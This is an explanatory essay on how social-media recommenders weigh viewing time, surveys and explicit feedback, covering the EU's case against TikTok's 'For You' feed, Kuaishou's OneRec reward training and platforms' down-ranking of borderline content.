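The main practical difficulty is that survey answers are rare. Facebook collects thousands a day about its short videos, but these videos get far more likes and views, so the answers can easily have little effect on a model trained on all the data together. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a way to address this. Facebook asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from one to five, and reduces each answer to a yes or a no. It then trains a small model on these answers. The small model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions, so it doesn't have to learn about users and videos from scratch. Facebook gives videos with high predicted interest a modest boost and moves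 those with low predicted interest down. It also uses the predictions at retrieval to find more candidates that users would say interest them.

This design is partly a way of choosing weights. The small model learns how much a predicted like or a predicted minute of viewing should count as a sign of interest, which Facebook's engineers had to decide largely by judgement in 2017. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube system that also automates this choice, learning how to combine predictions of short-term behaviour to maximize long-term satisfaction. But if two videos have identical inputs, a small model like Facebook's will predict the same survey answer for both, even if people would answer differently about them.

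### How good the predictions are

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in answers that the predictions account for, which here is about 4%. The rest comes from things the model misses, including whatever leads the same person to answer differently on different days.

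A prediction this weak is of little use for judging how one person will respond to one video, but it can still change a feed. Suppose half of all answers are favourable and the platform splits its videos into a better and a worse half by predicted answer. If the correlation between a video's half and the actual answer is 0.2, about 60% of answers would be favourable in the better half and 40% in the worse. That difference adds up over millions of recommendations, though its size will vary, because platforms found that the same model did better on some subjects and some users than on others.

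Meta reports different measures for its interest model. Users agreed that about 48.3% of the videos picked by Facebook's earlier rule of thumb matched their interests, compared with 63.2% of the new model's picks. The new model also found 66.1% of the videos that truly interested users, up from 45.4%. It is clearly better, but users still disagreed with more than a third of its picks.

Survey answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants often got different results from asking whether a post made the user angry than from asking whether it would make people angry. Five-point scales produce mostly fours and fives, and so many videos are "worth your time" that the question barely separates good videos from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives as answers, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

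Platforms choose the wording of their surveys, which can undermine the claim that a survey lets users decide. Several platforms tried questions until they found one whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can use an innocuous question in this way to justify a more controversial intervention. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation.

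A well-chosen survey question can still help. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added the predicted answer to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The question doesn't mention accuracy, so people must have tended to find misinformation less worth their time, or at least the model predicted that they would. This was a single test, known from an internal document, and it was too short to show whether the effect would last once publishers adapted.

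Surveys can also target bad experiences. *USM* (2024) presents a survey model that corrects for bias in the answers. After the model launched on a large platform, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and survey answers that a video was inappropriate by 2.06%.

### Whether surveys keep people coming back

Platforms have a strong reason to use surveys if happier users return more often. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues in 2024 that at least one of their predictions of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other predictions did not, and the result depended on the survey question's wording and on how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

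*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by eight Meta researchers, proposes asking people how likely they are to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers compared this question with two about the present, which ask whether the video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time.

Between December 2024 and January 2025, Meta asked separate samples of users in 18 countries the three questions. The new question received 63,708 answers. It appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped, because surveying only finished videos would miss most of what people dislike. The researchers gave more weight to answers from people who resembled those who hadn't responded.

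They then tested whether a user's answer about a single video helped predict if the user would return to watch videos the next day. A model given the user's past 28 days of activity, that day's activity and their reactions to the video was right 78.0% of the time. Adding the answer to the new question raised this to 83.0%. Answers about interest or time well spent did not significantly improve accuracy. For people who had used the platform little, the new question raised accuracy from 73.0% to 76.0%.

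Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that a platform can learn something from stated intent that it doesn't learn from behaviour. But an answer may depend more on the person than on the video. Someone who is tired of the app may say "unlikely" after any video and then stay away. Such answers help a platform predict who will return, but they don't help it decide which video to show that person.

The live test deals with this objection more directly because it changed the feed. Meta trained a model to predict whether a user would answer "likely" or "very likely", leaving out neutral answers. The prediction, p, then adjusted each video's score:

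- If p was above 0.76, the video received a fixed boost.
- If p was between 0.38 and 0.76, the score stayed the same.
- If p was below 0.38, the score fell by an amount proportional to 0.38 − p.

Meta chose the upper threshold so that the predictions would be right for 80% of the videos it boosted. It aimed for only 60% on demotions, so the system also pushed down many videos that users would have rated well.

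Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026), or about one extra session for every 3,300. Reported content fell more, by 1.36%, and presses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%. The rise in sessions is much less impressive than the gain in forecasting accuracy, perhaps because the forecast used people's real answers. The live feed had only predicted answers, which the model based partly on behaviour predictions the feed already used.

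Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test can't establish long-run value. Facebook's two-year experiment with fewer quality terms also showed that a small gain over two weeks is weak evidence.

On Facebook Reels, however, Meta used the interest question, which hadn't helped to predict next-day returns, and still reports better retention in a test with over 10 million users. It doesn't give the size of that gain, although it gives figures for others, such as a 5.4% rise in high survey ratings and a 5.2% rise in total engagement. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because an answer about one video may not predict whether the viewer returns the next day, while a feed with many more interesting videos could bring people back. But without a figure for retention, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the effect was large enough to matter.

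### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers outside the platforms have compared behaviour and stated wishes on the same posts. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

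Tweets chosen by the engagement ranking scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on expressed anger than those in the chronological feed, and 0.24 higher on hostility towards the other political side. A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around their average. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading the engagement-ranked tweets.

Users liked the engagement ranking's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. Twitter's experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so in politics, at least, it held their attention with tweets they said they didn't want.

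Milli and colleagues next worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have looked like. They gave each tweet 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for a "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement ranking.

But the feed was less hostile almost entirely because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. It was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents. Its effect on how readers felt about the two sides also didn't differ significantly from that of the engagement ranking. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore show them fewer tweets from their opponents without reducing attacks on those opponents.

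The experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected half of them. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility towards the other side in the feed, without showing people more tweets from their own side. This suggests that a platform can combine stated preferences with a separate measure of hostility. However, no participant used either feed, so the study can't show how people would have behaved with one over several weeks.

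### Behaviour against stated preference

The argument for using behaviour is that people show what they value by how they spend their time. YouTube argued in 2012 that viewers who watch more are happier with what they have found. It had a commercial reason to believe this, since it also said that longer viewing brings its partners more revenue. Behaviour is also practical to collect, because every user supplies it constantly without having to answer questions.

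Some actions are also much better evidence than a click. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model, tested on Pinterest, that was trained to predict whether users would return to images they had saved on the site. Someone who comes back to an image has had time to reconsider it. Although the model changed recommendations on only one part of the site, the number of active users rose by 0.1%, and the number of sessions longer than five minutes rose by 0.41%. A platform that can record an action reflecting considered judgement may not need a survey to learn which items people value.

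Defenders of surveys reply that people can pay attention to content they don't approve of. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. YouTube has moved towards this position. Beaupré, a director there, told Search Engine Journal that the company tries to understand how viewers feel about the time they spend, as well as what they do. Cunningham and colleagues name wider use of item-level surveys as one of the two most promising near-term steps for platforms.

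Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, doubts that YouTube acts on what it says about satisfaction, and argues that evidence including the 2019 paper by Google's engineers suggests engagement still comes first. An outsider can't easily settle this, because adding a survey term proves little if its weight is small. YouTube's weights also vary between people and situations, according to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*. For example, time spent may count for more on a television, while a like may count for more on a phone, where it is easier to give.

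A platform can use each kind of signal to check the other. If viewing time rises while fewer people in a random sample rate their videos highly, the feed is probably showing people videos that they watch but don't value. A model that predicts survey ratings is failing if the predicted ratings rise but the real ones don't. If the real ratings rise too but people stop watching or coming back, they may be rating videos highly because they think they ought to like them.

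Viewing time and survey responses can both favour a false video. Goodrow pointed out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube doesn't want to recommend that video, no matter how long that person watches or how many stars they give it, and relies on human raters to identify such videos.

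## Removing a signal or retraining on different data

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's rulebook for online platforms. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more videos of that type the feed recommends. It thinks these "rabbit holes" can harm mental health when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

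The DSA requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their design (Article 34) and to reduce them (Article 35). Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission faults TikTok on both counts, and that the reasoning could extend to other large platforms with similar feeds. TikTok mixes other subjects into the feed, but the Commission thinks it adds too few to make the harmful series much rarer. TikTok also gives viewing time more weight than a user's explicit request to see less of something. According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

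Officials told reporters they had obtained internal documents and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that they chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules because they were concerned with the effect of repetition. One official said the team hadn't needed the exact algorithm. The Commission keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders can't yet check its claim about the weight of viewing time.

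TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reported on 24 November that the case was still at the preliminary stage and that TikTok could inspect the file, reply in writing and offer changes to avoid a penalty. Otherwise, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. By then the Commission had accused TikTok of five breaches without fining it, and had closed the one about advertising after TikTok made binding commitments. Meta's settlement over the reporting of illegal content took about thirteen months from the preliminary findings, with its commitments becoming binding in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times'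 *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

Officials have described the central demand in two ways. According to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), one official told Politico that TikTok should give explicit signals, such as a press of "not interested", more weight than implicit ones. An engineer could do that by editing weights, though enough viewing could still outweigh a single press. The Commission's list goes further and includes what Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* describes as "disabling viewing time as an indicator for recommending content", which is a much larger job than editing weights.

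### Five places where viewing time enters

TikTok's system may differ in detail from X's, but in any pipeline of that kind, viewing time can be a term in the value model, an input in the user's history, a training target, the target of retrieval, and the measure the company uses to decide which changes to launch. A hypothetical user might watch weight-loss videos to the end but never like or share one.

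The easiest change is to the value model, where TikTok could set the weight on predicted viewing time to zero. But the user's history may still record the seconds spent on each video, and the ranking model can use those seconds to predict other actions, such as a visit to the creator's profile. If those predictions have positive weights, long viewing still helps move weight-loss videos up the feed.

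Deleting the number of seconds watched from the history might not be enough either. If TikTok builds the history only from videos that a user watched past some cutoff, the list of videos still reflects viewing time. TikTok already lets users reset the feed, but Clubic's *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* points out that the system then resumes counting what they watch.

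The training target is harder to change. Even without viewing times in its input, a model can predict from someone's age, location and likes that they will watch weight-loss videos for a long time, because it learned the pattern from other people's viewing. Removing the target means training a new version. If the engineers start from the old model's parameters to save time, the new version will keep some of what the old one learned from viewing time. Deleting the output for viewing time from a system like YouTube's in 2019 would also leave some of this learning in place, because viewing time had helped to train the networks that the outputs shared.

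Suppose TikTok makes all these changes to ranking but doesn't change retrieval. Retrieval, trained to find videos the user will watch for a long time, sends 500 candidates, and 400 of them are about weight loss. Even a ranking model that picked at random would then fill about 80% of the feed with weight-loss videos. X's recent move towards reading time includes a new retrieval model, so anyone who wanted to undo it would also have to change more than ranking.

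Finally, a signal can still shape the feed through the company's decisions about which changes to launch. Even if neither of two versions of a feed has a term for viewing time, TikTok is selecting for viewing time if it always keeps the version on which people spend longer. Twenty successive changes that each raise viewing time by 0.2% would raise it by about 4% in total. No one would find this selection in the code, since each change might concern something else, such as the weight on shares or the number of candidates from each source.

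Each of these places needs its own check. An investigator could run two audit accounts (accounts set up by researchers to record what a feed shows) that behave identically, except that one lingers on weight-loss videos. If the feeds come to differ, the platform is still using something about that account's viewing. If they stay alike, the platform may have removed viewing time from the account's history but still trained the model on other users' viewing time. The test can't detect the use of viewing time in launch decisions, because those decisions affect both accounts equally. To detect that, a regulator would need the records of experiments and the reasons for approving them.

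### Signals that stand in for viewing time

Platforms often record finishing a video, replaying it and scrolling on separately, but all three depend on how long someone watched. If the video's length is known, the viewing time determines whether the person finished it.

A few of these entries together come close to restoring the original measurement. Suppose a model predicts for a 40-second video that 80% of viewers will reach the 10-second mark, 60% the 20-second mark, 50% the 30-second mark and 40% the end. Everyone who reaches a mark has watched the whole 10 seconds before it, so average viewing time is at least:

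10 × (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) = 23 seconds

If nobody replays the video, the average viewing time is at most 10 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 29 seconds. Four predictions that a platform could call "completion signals" therefore give this average to within six seconds.

The effect on a ranking can be just as direct. In another invented example, a weight-loss clip and a cooking clip are both 30 seconds long. For the weight-loss clip, the model predicts 24 seconds of viewing, a 70% chance of finishing, a 20% chance of a replay and a 5% chance of a like. For the cooking clip, the same predictions are 12 seconds, 30%, 5% and 15%. The weights are 0.1 per second of viewing, 1 for finishing, and 2 each for a replay and a like.

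| Terms in the formula | Weight-loss clip | Cooking clip | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, finish, replay, like | 3.6 | 1.9 | Weight loss |
| Finish, replay, like | 1.2 | 0.7 | Weight loss |
| Replay, like | 0.5 | 0.4 | Weight loss |
| Like | 0.1 | 0.3 | Cooking |

The order changes only after the platform removes all three terms that depend on viewing. In practice, some stand-ins for viewing would be less obvious. People who watch a video for a long time are also more likely to open its comments or look at the creator's profile, and no rule could sensibly ban the use of every action that goes with watching.

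A platform could measure how much of the old signal remains in the new scores by comparing them with actual viewing times. If the new formula still orders videos almost as viewing time would, the removal has changed little. TikTok would therefore have to keep recording viewing time to show that its recommendations no longer use it.

Removing viewing time completely would also have drawbacks. Flicking past a weight-loss video after one second is a clear and effortless sign of disinterest. Without viewing time, the feed couldn't use that sign, and the person would have to find a button instead. There would also be very little information about people who watch without pressing anything. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that TikTok prides itself on tailoring a feed to a new user within minutes, which would be difficult with only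 occasional likes.

Dittmer, drawing on Amnesty International's research on TikTok, sees that speed as part of the danger. In some of Amnesty's tests, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a feed that included suicidal ideation in less than an hour. She wants binding standards that require feeds to use expressly signalled preferences by default. An optional alternative probably wouldn't reach many people. The DSA already gives users the right to a feed without personalisation, and an official said 0.2% of TikTok users choose it. The share may be low because the option is hard to find as well as because few people want it.

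What replaces viewing time also matters. If TikTok's remaining terms were mostly comments and shares, its feed might come to favour provocative posts, as Facebook's did after 2018. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. According to Martin, officials drew this rule directly from the TikTok investigation. Because of the word "solely", a platform could comply by adding one survey prediction with a tiny weight and keeping everything else.

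### Retraining on other people's behaviour

A platform can also change the records the model learns from while keeping the target and the formula the same. It might use only recent months, leave out accounts it suspects are fake, give some users' actions more weight, or train on data from a single country.

In January 2026, a joint venture took charge of TikTok's American user data and recommendation algorithm. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept a stake of just under 20%. The venture announced that it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on US user data and keep the algorithm in Oracle's US cloud. TikTok's chief executive had told staff in December 2025 that the retraining was meant to keep the feed free from outside manipulation.

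Retraining on US data changes predictions where Americans behave differently from other users. If viewers worldwide with a certain history tend to watch cricket clips to the end and Americans with the same history don't, the new model will rank cricket lower for those Americans. If the model is still trained to predict viewing time, it will learn what holds Americans' attention, so retraining won't make the feed less absorbing. Retraining also doesn't change the filters, the weights or the rules applied after scoring, because they don't come from the training data.

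Retraining on US data is also a limited remedy for manipulation. Training a new model from scratch can remove a bias in the old parameters, but the records of what Americans watched come from feeds that the old algorithm selected. If that algorithm had rarely shown videos on some political subject, the US data would contain few responses to them, and the new model would have little basis for recommending them.

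Within days of the takeover, users complained that new videos were getting no views, and some suspected political censorship. The joint venture blamed a power failure at a US data centre. So a sudden change in which videos spread is poor evidence that a retrained model has gone live, or of what it has learned.

### Learning from the feed's own choices

The US data is an example of a general problem: a recommender learns mostly from responses to items it chose itself. Within a session, a user's responses to a batch of mostly sad videos shape the next batch, and over weeks, the accumulated responses shape new versions of the model.

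The slower loop can preserve a mistake indefinitely. Suppose a group of users would like 10% of gardening videos and 6% of weight-loss videos, but the model starts with estimates of 2% for gardening and 6% for weight loss. It shows them only weight-loss videos, and they like 6% of them, as predicted. It never shows them gardening videos, so nothing corrects the 2%. More data of the same kind won't help, and comparing predictions with actual responses will reveal no error, because users respond only to the weight-loss videos, for which the estimate was already right.

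The platform can break the loop through random exposure, reserving a small share of slots for items it picks by chance. If it gives 1% of a million slots to random videos, split evenly among ten topics, gardening gets 1,000 showings and about 100 likes. That is enough to estimate gardening's true like rate to within roughly one percentage point, and the next version of the model will rank gardening above weight loss for these users.

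When videos are chosen at random, people see some they don't care for. On a site with millions of uploads, a purely random pick would usually be poor, so a platform would more likely choose at random among candidates that have already passed retrieval and the filters. This reduces the number of unwanted videos people see but can't correct mistakes in retrieval.

A milder method is to record how likely the feed was to show each item and correct for that in training. If a video had a 1% chance of appearing in a slot and did appear, its record counts 100 times, to make up for the 99 times the system showed something else. This removes the bias on average, but the result depends heavily on a few records of videos that were unlikely to appear. The method also can't correct for videos that had no chance of appearing, because they leave no records.

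Random exposure mainly improves what the model learns. It isn't a way to get a user out of a rabbit hole, because the other 99% of the slots still follow the current predictions until someone retrains the model.

### Training a feed by reward

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, deliberately built a recommender that learns from its own choices. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a single model that handles both retrieval and ranking. From a user's history, it generates three codes that together stand for a video, much as a language model generates words. The model first learns to predict which videos Kuaishou's feeds showed people. Reinforcement learning then assigns each recommended video a number, called the reward, and makes the model more likely to recommend videos with a high reward and less likely to recommend those with a negative reward.

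Such a system may have no separate weight on viewing time that an engineer can set to zero. Training builds the influence of whatever the reward measures into the model's parameters, and removing that influence requires further training with a different reward.

The earlier version, OneRec-V1, took its rewards from a reward model, a second network that predicts how good a recommendation is, with a score that combined several objectives. A reward model can rate videos that a user has never seen, but generating and rating these extra recommendations takes so much computing that Kuaishou could do it for only 1% of users. The OneRec Team also warn of reward hacking, in which the recommender learns to exploit quirks of the reward model without improving its recommendations. For example, if the reward model overrated videos with large captions, the recommender would choose more of them and its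 scores would rise, even if users didn't like the videos any better.

OneRec-V2 adds a reward that comes directly from users. Because long videos naturally get more seconds, Kuaishou compares each viewing with the same person's viewings of videos of similar length. If someone watches a 40-second video for 30 seconds, and watched nine out of ten comparable videos for no longer than that, the score is 0.9. The reward, A, is then:

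- A = +1 if the score is in the top quarter of the training batch and the user gave no negative feedback.
- A = −1 if the user gave explicit negative feedback, such as pressing "dislike".
- A = 0 in all other cases.

Pressing "dislike" on a video therefore overrides any amount of viewing, which is close to what the Commission wants from TikTok. But a user who watches one weight-loss video after another without pressing the button keeps generating rewards of +1. And if Kuaishou had to stop using viewing time, this rule would produce no positive examples.

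A platform that wants its feed to learn more from explicit dislikes has to solve a technical problem as well as collect the dislikes. In the usual training method, the push on a recommendation's probability is proportional to 1/p, where p is the model's current probability of making that recommendation. The push is 2 at p = 0.5 and 100 at p = 0.01. A large push makes sense for a good video that the model rarely recommends, but with disliked videos it means that training pushes hardest against recommendations the model already almost never makes, which can wreck the model. The OneRec Team limit the push on disliked videos to about 1/(1 − p), which is 1.01 when p = 0.01.

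The team tested each reward and a combination of the two on live users. The figures for Kuaishou's main app are changes relative to OneRec-V1.

| Measure | Reward model | Direct feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

All three versions also had a new network design, so the rewards account for only part of the gains over OneRec-V1. Comparing the columns with each other shows the effect of the rewards more clearly. The reward model produced far more comments and follows, while direct feedback produced slightly more time in the app. The same pattern appeared on Kuaishou Lite, the company's second app. The OneRec Team attributes it to the reward model combining several objectives, whereas their direct reward came mainly from playing time.

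These results don't demonstrate reward hacking, because a recommender that had merely fooled its reward model shouldn't have gained 15% more real comments. The team's claim that direct feedback can avoid reward hacking is also too strong. Direct feedback removes the errors of a separate reward model, but playing time, which supplies most of the reward, is only a proxy for what people value, like YouTube's watch time. The tests would not reveal a gap between playing time and what people value, because the team's most important measure of success is time in the app, which includes playing time.

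In another test relevant to the loop, the team trained one version with direct feedback on videos that Kuaishou's older pipeline had chosen, and another on a mixture that included OneRec's own recommendations. With only the older pipeline's videos, comments on the main app fell by 5.0% and the number of videos viewed by 0.9%. With OneRec's own recommendations included, comments rose by 6.4% and views by 0.7%. A model can evidently benefit from responses to its own choices, because they show where those choices were wrong. OneRec also records the probability of each recommendation it makes, which allows the kind of correction described above. The older pipeline is too complex to supply these probabilities, so the team treats its videos as if the current model had chosen them.

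In the main test, which ran for a week on 5% of traffic, OneRec-V2 raised time in the app by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite. Seven-day retention rose by only 0.069% and 0.034%. OneRec-V2 handled only some of the requests in that test, so the team ran another in which it handled all of them. In the second test, comments on the main app rose by 29%, but views of "cold-start" videos (new videos with few or no recorded responses) fell by 45% on Kuaishou and 37% on Kuaishou Lite. Cluster density rose by 12% and 8%, which probably means the recommended videos were more alike. The OneRec Team call this a critical challenge for future work.

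## Down-ranking content after the model has scored it

Viewing time and survey answers won't keep a flat-Earth video out of the feed if its viewers like it. Retraining the model won't help either, because its predictions are already correct. A platform that doesn't want to promote the video can down-rank it (also called demotion) by lowering its score or excluding it from recommendations while leaving it on the site.

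*How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a research review, finds that down-ranking is one of the measures platforms use most and that it remains understudied. Much of what outsiders know about down-ranking comes from company announcements and leaked documents.

### From a written definition to a classifier

A platform starts by defining what it wants to show less often. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat and blatantly false claims about the attacks of 11 September 2001. YouTube expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues,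 2020) points out that YouTube has declined to define "borderline" in detail beyond such examples.

Up to nine outside evaluators then judge each video in the sample, according to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*. Some topics require certified experts, such as doctors for claims about medical treatments. The evaluators train on the same public guidelines that Google uses for search results. YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations* distinguishes them from the reviewers who remove videos for breaking the rules.

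Using several raters reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each of nine people independently misjudged 30% of videos, the majority would be wrong about only 10% of them. The gain disappears if they all misread the guidelines in the same way.

The platform next trains a classifier, a model that predicts what the raters would have said about items they never saw. YouTube said in 2019 that its classifiers reviewed hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. It hasn't published them, but in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) describe one they built to detect conspiracy theories. It uses a video's transcript, title, description and tags, the text of up to 200 comments, and ratings of how toxic or incoherent those comments are. The text of the comments had the largest influence on the result, at 52%, so a video's classification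 depended largely on its audience. The classifier sometimes flagged videos that debunk conspiracy theories, which use many of the same words.

Once the classifier works well enough, the platform lowers the score of whatever it flags or keeps those items out of recommendations.

### How a small error rate adds up

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% are borderline. Its classifier catches 80% of the borderline posts and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

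| | Borderline | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 8,000 | 19,800 | 27,800 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 970,200 | 972,200 |

The platform demotes 27,800 posts, and only 29% of them are borderline. The classifier is right about 98% of ordinary posts, but there are so many of these that the 2% it wrongly flags outnumber the borderline posts it catches. If 10% of the posts were borderline, the same classifier would flag 80,000 borderline posts and 18,000 ordinary ones, and 82% of the demotions would be correct.

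A classifier's score on a test set can mislead when the content it targets is rarer in actual use than in the test set. Faddoul and colleagues tested their classifier on 340 videos chosen so that high and low scores were equally common. It caught 86% of the conspiracy videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial. If only 1% of videos were conspiratorial, a classifier that caught 86% of them would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.25% of the rest to be right 78% of the time.

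A platform can require more confidence before it demotes a post. If a stricter cutoff caught only 50% of the borderline posts but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the others, the platform would demote 5,990 posts, of which about 83% would be borderline. It would miss 5,000 borderline posts, up from 2,000.

A platform can also have people check the flagged posts. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that, depending on the type of content, Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. If reviewers erred in exactly one case in ten, they would confirm 7,200 of the 8,000 borderline posts and 1,980 of the 19,800 ordinary ones, so 78% of the remaining demotions would be correct. Facebook handled suspected false news similarly. Its classifier chose posts to send to outside fact-checkers, and the company demoted the ones they rated false.

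In January 2025 Meta decided that it had been demoting too much content. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes a post in which Meta's Joel Kaplan promised to drop most demotions based on a prediction that a post might break the rules, and to require greater confidence for the rest. Meta also stopped demoting misinformation in the United States. Requiring more confidence reduces wrongful demotions but lets more unwanted posts through, and Meta published no figures for either effect.

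### Multiplying, capping or excluding

A platform can multiply a flagged post's score by a number below one, cap the score, or exclude the post from recommendation. In an invented feed, the best ordinary post has a score of 500.

| Flagged post's score | After halving | With a cap of 100 | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 100 | Not recommended |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 100 | Not recommended |
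| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100 | Not recommended |

Halving the scores leaves two of the flagged posts above every ordinary one. Facebook had the same problem. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred, and that halving the score of a post its algorithms judged bad was usually enough to push it far down the feed. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as much as a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote, using "civic," the company's word for political and social content.

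Multiplication failed on the posts where it mattered most, since the feed shows posts with enormous scores widely. Anyone who checked the system by counting posts would have found that nearly all demotions worked. The year before, Facebook had claimed that down-ranking cut the future views of posts that fact-checkers rated false by more than 80% on average, according to *How can we combat online misinformation?* If Facebook averaged over posts rather than views, the claim could be true even though some false posts kept almost their whole audience. The 80% figure also excludes the views a post collected before anyone rated it.

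Still, multiplication has an advantage when the classifier is unsure. A platform can take 20% off the score of a doubtful post and 80% off that of a clear case. A wrongly flagged post can still reach people who are very likely to want it.

A cap works however high the original score was, but its effect depends on the rest of the feed. With a cap of 100, a flagged post would still come first if every other post in the user's feed scored below 100. Capped posts also tie with one another, so the platform needs another rule to order them. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers who run experiments on feeds, describes moving each flagged post down by a fixed number of places instead, such as 100, or by more if the post is more harmful. The size of the drop doesn't depend on the post's score.

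Exclusion is the easiest form to check, because a single flagged post among the recommendations proves there is an error. It also does the most harm to posts flagged by mistake. In the example with a million posts, 19,800 ordinary posts would lose all their recommended views. Platforms often limit the damage by excluding posts only from recommendations to people who don't follow the author. YouTube, for example, said that borderline videos could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers.

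### Why the ranking model pushes the other way

Zuckerberg gave the best-known argument for down-ranking in a note of 15 November 2018, the full text of which is in files from the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). He wrote that Facebook's research had found that people engage more with content the closer it comes to the limit of what is allowed, wherever the company draws that limit. Facebook had found this pattern with revealing photos that fell short of nudity and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech, and he thought it held for almost every kind of content.

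Some people had suggested that Facebook ban more content. Zuckerberg replied that this wouldn't remove the incentive to provoke, because different posts would then be closest to the limit and would draw the extra engagement. He wanted penalties that grew as a post approached the limit, so that the most provocative permitted posts would get the least distribution and people would have no reason to make them.

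If Zuckerberg was right, a ranking model trained on engagement gives borderline posts high scores because it correctly predicts that they will get more engagement. To discourage these posts, the platform has to apply a penalty large enough to cancel the advantage they get from being borderline.

| Post | Score from predictions | Halve C and D | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, far from the limit | 100 | 100 | 100 (× 1) |
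| B, closer | 150 | 150 | 90 (× 0.6) |
| C, near the limit | 250 | 125 | 75 (× 0.3) |
| D, just inside it | 400 | 200 | 60 (× 0.15) |

Halving the scores of C and D leaves D, the most provocative post, in first place. The graded penalty reverses the order, but only by cutting D's score by 85% and B's by 40%, even though B isn't close to breaking any rule. A platform that wants to remove the incentive completely therefore has to demote a lot of fairly harmless content.

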